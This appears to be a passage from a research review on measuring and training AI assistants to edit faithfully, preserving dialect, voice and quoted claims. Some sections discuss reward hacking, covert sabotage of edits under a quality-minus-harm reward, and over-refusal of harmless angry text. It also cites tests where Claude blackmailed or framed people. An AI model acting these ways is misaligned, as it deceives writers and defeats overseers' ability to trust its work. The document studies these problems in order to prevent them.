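Measuring faithful editing requires at least four separate scores: how much the assistant changed, how much of the writer's voice survived, whether the claims and stance stayed the same, and whether a harmful text became more effective. Most studies report one or two of these. The score they use most often, similarity of meaning, can be very high even when the edit has removed the writer's voice.

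### Similar meaning, missing voice

A similarity score usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Van Nuenen calculated similarity for the 300 personal stories and also tested whether each rewrite could still be matched to its original. The table shows both results for the plain request to improve the story.

| Assistant | Similarity of meaning | Matched to original by letter patterns | Matched by common words |
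|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.90 | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Unrelated stories or guessing | 0.22 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three assistants appear to have edited faithfully if you look only at the first column. The last column uses Burrows's Delta, a standard method in authorship research that compares how often texts use very common words. Its results nearly match those from the letter patterns, so the loss of style doesn't depend on a single measure.

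The similarity score is a reasonable measure of meaning. Navneet and colleagues found that their score agreed well with human judgments (r = 0.82), even though it barely changed when dialect markers were lost.

### Four scores

| Score | How to get it | Good result for a harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of edit | Compare the changes with the smallest correction that meets the request | Few extra changes |
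| Voice | Count surviving dialect markers, compare style with the writer's other texts, and match edits to their originals | Little loss |
| Claims and stance | List the claims before editing and check each one afterwards | All kept at the same strength, none added |
| Change in harm | Ask readers how credible, persuasive and usable each version is | Not scored |

Averaging the four scores would bring back the original problem, because a high score for meaning could cancel out a low one for voice. Refusals also need their own count, because they leave no edited text to score and are the right response to only some requests.

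### Size of the edit

Research on grammatical error correction, the automatic fixing of mistakes in sentences, offers a way to measure the size of an edit. People write reference corrections, and a program compares the system's changes with theirs. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, describe one tradition, minimal-edit correction, as fixing grammar, spelling and punctuation while keeping the original phrasing. The other tradition, fluency correction, allows much more rewording to make a sentence sound native. *JFLEG* (2017), a well-known fluency collection, has four human rewrites for each of 1,511 sentences, with the stated aim of making text more "native sounding".

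That aim makes a fluency reference a poor standard for a letter in Indian English. A system could earn a higher score by replacing "do the needful", since many readers elsewhere would find the replacement more natural. A minimal-edit reference is closer to what a writer wants when they ask an assistant to "correct this".

Minimal-edit scores start with two numbers. Precision (P) is the share of the system's changes that appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's corrections that the system made. The usual way to combine them is:

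F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that researchers in the field consider a wrong change worse than a missed error. The same priority suits sensitive text, where a writer can accept a leftover typo more easily than the removal of an insult.

Assistants do poorly on this measure when the request is plain. Karpo and Chernodub asked the small open model Qwen3-8B to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, and fewer than half of its changes matched the reference (45% precision, 47% recall). Telling it to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase raised precision to 56% but cut recall to 28%. Better instructions can help a strong model much more. With a carefully developed prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F0.5 of 78.3 out of 100 on a standard test, almost matching the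 78.7 of the best single model trained specially for the task.

They also found that models changed less of the text when they received several sentences at once. A test that feeds an assistant one sentence at a time may therefore overstate how heavily it would edit a whole letter. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) notes that models sometimes add remarks such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence". Researchers should remove these before they count changes.

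The existing references have a more serious weakness for judging edits to dialect, because most of the writers were learners of English and the annotators corrected them towards a standard variety. One of the 25 standard error categories is missing determiners, so a dropped "the" counts as a mistake even though dropping articles can be a feature of Indian English.

Suppose an annotator working to American English corrects the complaint letter by changing "infront", deleting "about" and deleting "only". The faithful proofread changes only "infront", so its precision is 1, its recall is a third and its F0.5 is 0.71. An edit that made all three changes would have an F0.5 of 1, even though it removed two dialect markers. The reference corrections therefore have to be written by editors who speak the writer's variety of English.

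A request like "Make this professional" has no single smallest correction. Several editors could each produce a version, as *JFLEG*'s did, and the assistant's edit could be compared with the range of theirs. According to the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), comparing individual edits shows exactly what changed but depends on how annotators marked them, while judging the whole sentence allows for different good answers but gives less detail.

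### Retention of voice

Counting dialect markers, as the Identity Erasure Rate (IER) does, is the most direct test of whether an edit preserved a regional voice. But the count doesn't measure the writer's personal habits, such as the letter's short, flat sentences.

Style embeddings can capture some of those habits. They are lists of numbers like the ones used for meaning, but developers train them to be similar for texts that share an author or style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 programs on 96 datasets and found no single best one. The table shows some of the programs' scores out of 100. These scores combine several kinds of test, so they are not percentages of correct answers.

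| Program | Recognising dialect | Recognising an author | Ignoring a misleading topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 57 | 60 | 44 |
| CISR | 55 | 59 | 32 |
| STAR | 49 | 72 | 14 |
| LUAR (two versions) | 42–44 | 76–77 | 11 |
| E5-large (built for meaning) | 22 | 59 | 5 |

LUAR is the best of these at recognising authors, but it is among the weaker style programs at recognising dialect. Baumler and colleagues used it to study whether people could restore their own style to AI drafts, after checking that it was the best at telling their participants apart. It was a sensible choice for measuring individual style, but it could easily fail to detect the loss of a dialect feature such as "discuss about".

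The last column matters even more for editing. It shows how well a program matches texts by style when another text on the same topic is included as a distraction. *StyleDistance* (2024) notes that LUAR captures content as well as style. An edited letter has nearly the same content as its draft, so LUAR could rate the two as similar even if the style had changed a lot. A fairer test compares both the draft and the edit with the same person's writing on other subjects, and checks whether the edit is further from it.

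Even the best dialect score is weak evidence that a program can judge edits. That score comes from three datasets: tweets in African American English (AAE) paired with standard English versions written by annotators, AI-generated sentences in five varieties, and short examples of 53 varieties from a linguistic atlas. These test whether a program can group or match sentences by variety, but not whether its score falls when an edit removes three of the five dialect markers in a letter.

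Researchers can check that directly by having speakers of the variety remove the markers from some drafts one at a time. A valid score would fall with each removal but hardly change when someone corrected "infront". Using several style embeddings can't replace this check. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) found that six of them captured much the same information, so they could all miss the same thing.

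A program trained on dialect from the start might do better. In *IDIOLEX*, Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained one on Reddit comments from regional communities. They taught it that two sentences should usually be closest when one person wrote both, less close when they came from different people in the same community, and least close when they came from different communities. Its scores were only loosely related to similarity of meaning (r = 0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic). When it compared Arabic sentences with the same meaning, it still rated those from nearby dialects as more alike. So far it covers only Spanish and Arabic.

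Matching edits to their originals works without any marker list:

recovery rate = edits whose closest original is the right one ÷ all edits

This test needs a large set of texts, so it can rate an assistant but not an individual letter. The result also depends on which texts are in the set. One Indian English letter would be easy to find among 300 American ones even after a heavy edit, so the other letters should be in the same variety of English and on similar subjects.

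### Claims and stance

To check the claims, someone who hasn't seen the edit lists what the draft asserts, asks for or refuses. Two other people then compare the list with the edited version and mark each item as kept, weakened, strengthened, reversed or missing. They also write down anything new. The score is:

claim retention = claims kept at their original strength ÷ claims in the original

Checking a claim's strength separately matters because an edit can keep the claim but weaken it, as when "HR told me to forget it" becomes "HR advised me to move on".

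Measuring stance also requires a judgment about the whole text. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted the essays on money and happiness into three categories (for, against and neutral). These categories can show a large group of essays drifting towards neutrality, but they are too coarse for assessing a single edit. An edit could remove the "perhaps" from an essay, or the anger from a complaint, without changing the text's category.

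### Change in harm

An edit can lower a text's toxicity score without making the text less harmful. A toxicity classifier would probably rate the polished notice about Flat 12 as safer than the original, and the sensitivity shift, which tracks how offensive the wording is, would also improve, but neighbours might be more willing to follow the polished notice.

Researchers should measure the effect on readers. They could randomly show each reader either the original notice or an edited one and ask how official it looks, whether its request seems reasonable and whether they would go along with it. For each question:

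change in harm = average rating of the edited text − average rating of the original

Suppose readers in a hypothetical study rate the original notice 2 out of 7 for looking official and the polished version 5. The edit has made the notice more effective, regardless of any change in its toxicity. Each reader should see only one version, because someone who compared them side by side would notice the polish and discount it. The notices should describe invented families, and the researchers should explain the study's purpose to readers afterwards.

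This score makes sense only for texts with a harmful aim, and people must identify those texts before editing begins. Making the complaint letter more credible would be a good result. For the same reason, ratings of persuasiveness should not count against an assistant that helps with a political leaflet.

### Scoring the letter

The table shows scores for the two edited versions of the complaint letter and a third that falls between them. The middle version keeps "Respected Sir" and "kindly" but changes "do the needful" to "take the necessary action", "discuss about it" to "discuss it", and "in the bathroom only" to "right there in the bathroom". All three versions correct "infront". The reference version corrects only that word, as an editor of Indian English would. Each changed word or phrase counts as one edit.

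| | Proofread | Partly standardised | Smooth rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Edits needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Markers kept | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| IER | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Claims kept at full strength | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Does "dirty villager" survive? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the refusal to forget survive? | Yes | Yes | No |

The five claims are the request for action, the insult in front of everyone, HR's reply, the crying in the bathroom and the refusal to forget. Only the request is as strong in the smooth rewrite as in the original.

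The insult and the refusal need their own rows because neither is a dialect marker. An assistant could keep all five markers, change "called me 'dirty villager'" to "made an inappropriate remark", and still get an IER of 0. The letter would still sound Indian but would have lost its best evidence. The middle version is a good edit for a writer who wanted more standard English but a poor one for a writer who asked only for corrections, so the scores mean little unless the reader knows what the writer asked for.

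### Has anyone tested dialect and sensitive content together?

No study seems to have varied both the dialect and the sensitivity of the same texts and then had a model edit them. The closest studies each leave out part of this design.

| Study | Compares dialects? | Compares sensitive and neutral text? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navneet and colleagues | Yes | No | Edits |
| Ferrara and colleagues | No | Yes | Paraphrases |
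| Törnberg | Yes | Not for the same task | Labels |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Yes | No | Continues and labels |

Törnberg's study comes closest to testing whether conflict makes a model treat dialect differently, but its results can't show this because the models rated the confrontational messages for anger and toxicity and the calm self-introductions for other qualities.

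The combination matters because the two problems could make each other worse. A model that reads AAE as angry might rewrite an angry letter in AAE much more heavily than it would for either the dialect or the anger alone. The effects might also simply add up, or a model might become more careful with words when the subject is serious.

### An experiment with matched texts

The missing experiment would give each assistant four versions of every letter, combining dialect or standard English with sensitive or neutral content. The neutral versions of the complaint might report that the manager changed the writer's shift. The assistants would edit all four versions under several requests, such as "fix only the spelling", "correct this", "make this professional" and "improve this but keep my voice".

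Speakers of the dialect should write the letters. Converting standard text by rule is quicker, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier research showing that artificial AAE underestimates the effects of real AAE. Existing pairs of tweets are also available, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that the AAE tweets in one widely used set may contain more profanity than their standard versions, so a model could be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. The paper recommends writing new texts for each audit, based on how people use the system.

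The standard letters need something to count as well. Wherever the dialect version has a marker, the researchers would note the matching words in the standard version, such as "please" for "kindly", and check whether those survive. This shows how much an assistant rewrites any text, whatever the dialect. Suppose the results for one request are as follows (again, the figures are invented):

| Content | Standard features kept | Dialect features kept | Gap |
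|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Sensitive | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

The extra loss of dialect in sensitive text is the difference between the two gaps:

(90 − 50) − (95 − 70) = 15 points

This calculation is called a difference-in-differences. The standard letters show that 5 points of the 20-point fall in the dialect letters, from 70% to 50%, come from heavier editing of sensitive text in general. A study with only dialect letters would have attributed the whole fall to how the assistant treats dialect in sensitive text.

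However, the answer depends on whether researchers compare percentage points or ratios. In the same table, sensitive content doubles the share of standard features lost, from 5% to 10%, but raises the share of dialect features lost by only two-thirds, from 30% to 50%. As a ratio, the increase is larger for standard features. Percentage points seem the better choice here because they reflect how many features a writer loses, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

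They would also need many letters. Suppose the share of features kept varies between letters with a standard deviation of 35 points for dialect and 20 for standard English. With 100 letters in each of the four groups, the margin of error around the 15 points would be about 11 points either way, or somewhat less if matched versions give similar results. With 20 letters in each group, it would be about 25 points, and the experiment could easily miss the effect.

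The same letters can show whether an assistant softens reported insults. If it keeps "dirty villager" in 90% of the complaints in standard English but only 70% of those in Indian English, the writers who use dialect are losing evidence as well as voice. A separate set of hostile notices, also in both varieties, would show whether the assistant refuses to edit a notice in one variety but polishes the same notice in the other.

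### What the counts can miss

A marker list is always incomplete. Navneet and colleagues list 52 markers for Indian English, 32 for Singaporean and 24 for Nigerian, and acknowledge that India alone has several Englishes. If a list omitted final "only", an edit that deleted the word from the complaint letter but kept the other four markers would still get an IER of 0.

IER also gives misleading scores when an assistant caricatures a writer's voice by adding markers. It is calculated by subtracting the number of markers in the edited text from the number in the original, then dividing by the number in the original. If an assistant kept the letter's five markers and added two more, the IER would be (5 − 7) ÷ 5, or −0.4, which looks better than the perfect score of 0. In an average, this negative score would also offset real losses in other letters. Researchers should track each original marker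 and count additions separately.

Counting the regional words that remain after an edit cannot detect false preservation, where a word such as "kindly" survives but loses its force, so someone has to read the whole letter.

AI judges are cheap, but they can disagree widely. Ferrara and colleagues had both six open models and human experts rate the same sentences. For taboo sentences, the models' estimates of the average drop after paraphrasing ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 levels, compared with the experts' 1.7. The estimates varied partly because the models disagreed about which sentences were taboo.

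Bias in automated scoring is harder to deal with than disagreement. *How AI Fails* (2025) also describes toxicity classifiers that tend to flag harmless African American English (AAE). If an assistant's edits are scored by such a classifier, it could improve its safety score just by turning AAE into standard English. Before using an AI judge, researchers should test it on matched AAE and standard English texts that AAE speakers have approved as equivalent. If the judge rates the standard English versions higher, it will tend to score the loss of dialect as an improvement.

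Human judges also need a careful procedure, and Ferrara and colleagues offer a good model. Their two experts rated each sentence blind and independently, and could answer "difficult to say". For edited letters, the judges should speak the writer's dialect and answer separate questions about whether the text sounds natural, whether it exaggerates the dialect, and whether it keeps the original's respect or anger.

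Speakers won't always agree. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three AAE speakers checked translated tweets. All three agreed on meaning 91% of the time, but on whether the text translated back into AAE sounded natural only 80% of the time. They came from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, so a test of letters from Georgia would need Southern speakers as well. The writer should also be a judge where possible. Other speakers of Indian English can say whether "I will not forget it" sounds natural, but only the writer knows whether an edited version still expresses the refusal they intended.

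## How can a model be trained to edit faithfully?

Developers can make a model edit more faithfully without retraining it, by restricting which words it may change or by adjusting its internal calculations while it writes. Retraining can change the model's behavior more thoroughly, but the result depends on whose preferences the training rewards. Nobody seems to have trained an assistant to keep both a writer's dialect and their sensitive content, so anyone designing such training has to draw on studies with other aims.

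### Protecting words in the draft

Asking a model to keep regional expressions only partly works, so Navneet and colleagues also tried two methods that don't depend on how the model interprets an instruction. The first constrains the model to copy tagged dialect markers, and it reduced IER by 47%. A constraint that always worked would have reduced it by 100%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but perhaps the constraint only made copying more likely, or the tagging missed some markers.

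The same method could protect sensitive content. A program can find most quotations by their punctuation, so a developer could tag "dirty villager" along with the letter's five markers. This would take little work and could stop the assistant from softening quoted words without telling the writer, though it still needs testing. The tags would have to depend on the request. If the writer asks for American English, the assistant should untag "discuss about" and keep the tag on the insult.

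The other method is reranking. The model writes five versions of the edit, and a program keeps the one with the highest score:

score = SPS − 0.3 × IER

SPS is the similarity of meaning between draft and edit. Reranking five versions of an edit reduced IER by 31%, but it can't help when all five drop the same word. Models asked for a more professional text erased 71.5% of politeness markers. At that rate, if the five versions were independent, there would be an 81% chance that at least one kept a given "kindly". The real chance is probably lower, because versions from the same model tend to be alike. The version that keeps "kindly" may also lose "Respected Sir".

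The formula also has a more serious flaw, which shows up when it scores the complaint letter. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Version of the letter | SPS | IER | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rewrite | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Partly standardised | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Proofread | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Proofread, with two extra markers | 0.97 | −0.4 | 1.09 |

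The proofread scores higher than both of the heavier edits, as it should. But a version that leaves "infront" uncorrected scores slightly higher than the proofread, and one with markers the writer never used scores highest. These misrankings may do little damage when the program is choosing between five ordinary edits, but they would matter much more if a developer trained a model on the score, because training would favour whatever scores highest, including edits that caricature the writer's voice.

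### Steering a model towards a dialect

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model is writing and leaves its training untouched. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses it to weaken the preference for standard English, in three steps:

1. **Find the dialect direction.** The researchers ran 7,000 text openings in AAE and their standard versions through the model. They subtracted the standard hidden state from the AAE one in each pair and averaged the differences.
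2. **Choose the layers.** In 1,200 other sentences, they added random noise to the model's representation of the dialect words. They then restored the original hidden state at one layer at a time and measured how far each restoration moved the model towards the AAE ending. This is called causal tracing. They kept the four layers with the largest effect.
3. **Steer.** As the model reads and writes, they add the dialect direction at those four layers:

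new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

Layers that mattered more in the second step get a larger weight. The researchers chose the strength for each model on separate tweets and then tested it on 2,000 new pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening. The prompt contained four worked examples. LoRA trains a model further with little compute by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model.

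| Model | Unmodified | Prompt with examples | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering did best on every model, and the models still chose standard endings after standard openings almost as often as before. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures, because unmodified Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time in the paper's main audit, and a different sample of the same tweets shouldn't lower that to 42.9%.

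Choosing layers by causal tracing helped, but steering four randomly chosen layers still achieved 30 to 70% of the improvement in the paper's main probability score, depending on the model. Too much steering also does harm. At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose the standard ending after a standard opening 68% of the time, down from 89%.

Most encouragingly, steering reduced caricature. In the blind comparison, the AAE speakers flagged 35.2% of the unmodified models' continuations as exaggerated, but only 5.1% of the steered ones. They also found the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of judgments, and the unmodified one in 9.8%. The drop in exaggeration is surprising, since steering pushes a model towards the dialect. It may have happened because the steering direction came from real tweets, whereas an unmodified model may fall back on a stereotype, but the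 paper doesn't test this.

These are continuations, so the results apply best to edits that require an assistant to write new sentences in the writer's variety. When it only corrects a draft, constant steering towards AAE could insert a "finna" the writer didn't use. The human comparison also left out posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms, because models often refuse or rewrite them, so it can't show whether steering works on sensitive text.

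Extending the method to Indian English would take thousands of matched pairs, but the collection Navneet and colleagues used contains only 624 markers. The developer would also need access to the model's hidden states, so a company building an editor on another company's closed model couldn't use this method.

### Suggesting edits one at a time

Some models edit a draft without rewriting all of it. *Reviser* (2026) trains one that moves a cursor through the text and inserts or deletes tokens. Words stay in the draft by default, whereas an ordinary assistant has to generate "kindly" again to keep it. However, a model trained on standardised examples could still learn to delete "kindly".

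Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to propose separate edits that a writer can accept or reject. This is the closest existing method to what faithful editing needs. Each suggestion gives the words to replace, the replacement and a reason. A writer could reject a suggestion to replace "dirty villager" with "an inappropriate remark" and still accept the correction to "infront".

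The researchers worked with arguments from online discussions that people or a classifier had judged inappropriate, for example because they were hostile, closed to other views or hard to understand. They defined an edit as human-like if it passed three tests:

- **Similarity:** the edited sentence stays about as close in meaning to the original as nearly all human edits do.
- **Fluency:** the edit doesn't make the sentence less grammatical or natural.
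- **Pattern:** the sequence of kept, deleted, added and replaced words resembles the sequences in human edits.

The standard for these tests came mainly from 172,692 edits that people had made to Wikipedia, research papers and Wikinews. A fourth classifier judged whether the whole argument was appropriate. The reward combined the results:

edit score = human-like edits ÷ all edits

argument score = appropriateness after making only the human-like edits (0 if there are none)

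reward = 0.5 × argument score + 0.5 × edit score

Suppose the model suggests four edits, three pass the tests, and the resulting argument scores 0.6 for appropriateness. The reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.675. In training, Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight sets of edits for each argument, and the sets that scored better than the others became more likely.

The table shows results on 225 new arguments. The last column gives BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context and is higher when the texts are more alike.

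| Model | Human-like edits | Arguments that became appropriate | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.543 | 0.404 | 0.707 |
| Rewarded only for appropriateness | 0.316 | 0.898 | 0.326 |
| Full reward | 0.669 | 0.422 | 0.742 |
| GPT-5, given only the prompt | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.630 |

A model rewarded only for appropriateness made 90% of the arguments acceptable to the classifier, largely by rewriting them. When the researchers kept only its human-like edits, the share fell to 32%. The model trained with the full reward made far fewer arguments appropriate but stayed much closer to what people had written.

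The gain in human-like edits partly reflects how it was measured, because the same classifiers supplied both the reward and the final score. Human raters barely noticed a difference, giving the trained model's suggestions 4.46 for human-likeness and the untrained model's 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 also came close to the trained model's share of human-like edits with a prompt alone, so special training may help a strong assistant less than a small one.

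### What the raters preferred

Ziegenbein and colleagues then ran the trained model on its own output, for 11 rounds in total. The share of appropriate arguments rose from 0.422 to 0.662, while similarity to the original, measured by BERTScore, fell from 0.742 to 0.499. Most individual edits still passed the similarity test in the last round, but small changes had added up. The researchers conclude that repeated editing makes a text more generically appropriate but less faithful to what its author intended. BERTScore also falls when only the wording changes, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much meaning was lost.

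Three native English speakers compared four revised versions of each of 100 arguments for overall quality. They ranked the version with 11 rounds of revision first 82% of the time and the version with one round first 9%.

This is a serious problem for preference training. The raters were hired readers, and nobody asked the people who wrote the arguments. A reader can reasonably prefer a calm, tidy argument, but that preference is weak evidence that the text still sounds like its author. If a developer used these rankings as training data, the model would learn to make 11 rounds' worth of changes in a single edit.

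Among the edits that raters scored highest for similarity, fluency, pattern and human-likeness was one that changed "I AM an atheist" to "I am an atheist", which keeps the claim but removes the writer's emphasis. The example in the model's prompt changes "RAPE" to "rape" and gives "Toxic Emotions" as the reason. That change may suit an online debate about abortion, where the example comes from, but in a survivor's statement the capitals could be the only sign of how the writer felt.

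The researchers recognise this danger and warn that their method could serve censorship or "tone policing", and that it could suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of writing, especially those of marginalised groups. They recommend that a person review every suggestion. This is good advice, but it doesn't fully protect the writer. The trained model made about eight suggestions per argument, and someone who accepts most of them in several rounds could still end up with a text they wouldn't have written. An editing program should therefore compare each new version with the first draft as well as the previous version.

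### Rewarding what the writer wants

The approach could still work for regional English with different data and a different reward. The pattern test could stay largely as it is, because it depends only on the sequence of operations, not the words. The fluency test would need replacing, because it was trained on edits to mostly standard English and on Gemini's judgments of what sounds natural. It would probably score the removal of "about" from "discuss about" as an improvement.

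Speakers of the variety would supply the new data:

1. They write letters in their own English, with and without sensitive content, and produce a matched standard version of each.
2. Editors who speak the variety make the smallest correction that each letter needs.
3. The original writers compare pairs of AI edits to their own letters. They say which edit did what they asked and, separately, which one still sounds like them.

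The writers' answers matter most, because only they know how formal they wanted to be. Asking two questions also prevents a polished edit from winning on general appeal. Navneet and colleagues recommend related steps, including reward models that account for politeness, but have not tested them.

For a request such as "correct this", a possible reward is:

quality = F0.5 × voice × claims

F0.5 compares the assistant's changes with the smallest correction. The Voice score is the number of original markers the assistant kept, divided by the total of original and added markers. The Claims score is the share of the writer's claims that the assistant keeps at full strength. The scores are multiplied so that a high one can't make up for a zero. The table applies this to the complaint letter.

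| Version of the letter | F0.5 | Voice | Claims | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Proofread, with two extra markers | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Partly standardised | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Proofread, but with the insult softened | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Smooth rewrite | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The proofread version now gets the highest reward by a clear margin, and returning the letter unchanged gets none. But the version with the softened insult comes second, even though only the smooth rewrite does more damage to the complaint. The reward therefore needs a firm rule that sets quality to zero if the assistant changes quoted words without being asked.

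The formula also has to change with the request. A model should earn full marks for leaving an error-free letter unchanged. "Make this professional" has no single correct answer, so the writers' judgment of whether the edit did what they asked would replace F0.5. If the writer wants American English, the voice score should ignore dialect markers. Training should include several requests for the same letter, because a model trained only on "correct this" might learn to resist every request for standard English.

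### Keeping harm out of the quality score

Training a model on a score of quality minus harm can teach it to sabotage edits secretly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilful edit of the notice about Flat 12 scores 1 for quality and 1 for harm, for a total of 0. An open refusal also scores 0. An edit that secretly weakens the notice might score 0.4 for quality and 0.2 for harm, for a total of 0.2. Training would then favour the weakened edit over both the skilful edit and the refusal.

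The model should decide whether a request is harmful before it edits, and that decision should have its own reward. People would label each pair of text and request before any editing. For a harmful request, an open refusal would earn 1 and any edit would earn 0. For a harmless request, a refusal would earn 0 and an edit would earn its quality score. Requests that deserve partial help, such as the flatmate advertisement with an illegal racial exclusion, would need a third label, under which an edit is rewarded only if the assistant mentions what it left out.

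The matched letters can also be used in training. If the model edits a complaint in standard English but refuses the same complaint in AAE, the refusal gets no reward, and the developer can tell from the pair that dialect made the difference. The labels need the same check, since a labeler who reads AAE as aggressive could pass that bias on to the model.

### How a model could game the rewards

A model in training has no interest in what a reward was meant to measure. *RLDE* (2026), which trains a model to edit documents in several passes, warns that reinforcement learning applied directly to editing can quickly settle on a degenerate strategy. Every reward for faithful editing offers at least one:

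| Reward | How a model could game it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the draft | Return the text unchanged | Count the errors it failed to correct |
| Surviving markers | Add markers, or leave errors near them alone | Track each original marker and penalise additions |
| Share of good edits | Make one trivial correction and stop | Count the errors it failed to correct |
| Similarity to the writer's other texts | Exaggerate the writer's habits | Give no extra credit for scoring above the draft |
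| Surviving claims | Paste the draft below the edit | Score only the text the writer would send |
| Harm judgment | Refuse anything angry or explicit | Include many angry, explicit but harmless texts |

The third row applies to the method of Ziegenbein and colleagues. A model that only changed "i" to "I" would get the full edit score, and only the argument score would reward further changes. Their results also include a version of the first problem. In one experiment, of the three edit tests, only similarity counted towards the reward. 95% of the resulting edits passed that test, but the edited arguments as a whole were far less similar to the originals than those produced before training (0.376 against 0.707), which shows that rewarding each edit doesn't protect the whole text.

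*Reviser* uses a more direct remedy. Its reward for writing includes a penalty if the model moves its cursor less than it did at the start of training, so the model can't do well by no longer moving it. A similar penalty for making too few corrections would be risky in editing, because some drafts need no corrections.

Training can amplify small flaws in a reward, just as it can amplify raters' slight preferences. Ziegenbein and colleagues set β, the penalty for moving away from the original model, at only about 0.0019. At the mathematical optimum, if one edit's reward were 0.01 higher than another's, training would multiply the odds of the model choosing it over the other by about 220. Even well short of that optimum, a long training run could turn a slight advantage for extra markers into a habit. Developers should keep some human judgments out of training and stop the run when the reward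 keeps rising but writers' opinion of the edits doesn't.

### Would a written principle carry over?

No set of examples can cover every regional variety, kind of text and request. A developer might instead teach the model a principle, such as "correct the errors and leave the writer's own words alone", and explain the reasons for it. Anthropic already trains Claude on a written constitution, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

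The best evidence on this approach comes from a very different problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional tests in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in order to reach its goal. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it did so:

| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
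|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar tests | 15% |
| Similar tests, with answers that discuss the ethics | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the tests than the other examples were, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to help. Yet it worked as well as a dataset of similar tests 28 times its size, and did better in a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

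In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This suggests that a few thousand examples of "keep 'kindly'" might teach a model about "kindly" and little else. Examples that explain why a politeness formula matters to the writer, or why a complaint needs the exact insult, might also help it edit a Nigerian letter or a Scottish memoir. Kutasov and colleagues did not test editing, however, and there is reason to expect weaker results there. A model may discuss blackmail at length before acting, but it can replace "kindly" with "please" without any sign that it considered the alternative. A principle seems more likely to improve decisions that the model does consider, such as whether to refuse openly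 or keep a slur in a witness statement.

More recent evidence from the same company is also less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also writes that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. A model's written reasoning would therefore be a weak test of whether it had absorbed a principle about editing, and its edits would be better evidence.

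The two findings are compatible, since some training can carry over well even if most does not. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving results on wider audits. They also say that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning and wouldn't stop a model from learning to game a badly designed reward. A model taught to respect the writer's voice would be unlikely to keep doing so if later training kept rewarding the smoothest version.

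A developer could fairly easily test whether the principle carries over by training three copies of a model. The first would train on corrected letters in Indian English and AAE, the second on the same letters with reasons for the corrections, and the third on both of these plus documents explaining the principle. All three would then edit texts in Nigerian and Singaporean English, which none of them had seen in this training, including some texts with quoted insults. If the second and third copies kept more regional markers and quoted insults than the first, the principle would have carried over. If all three did well only on Indian English and AAE, developers would need speakers and examples for each new variety.
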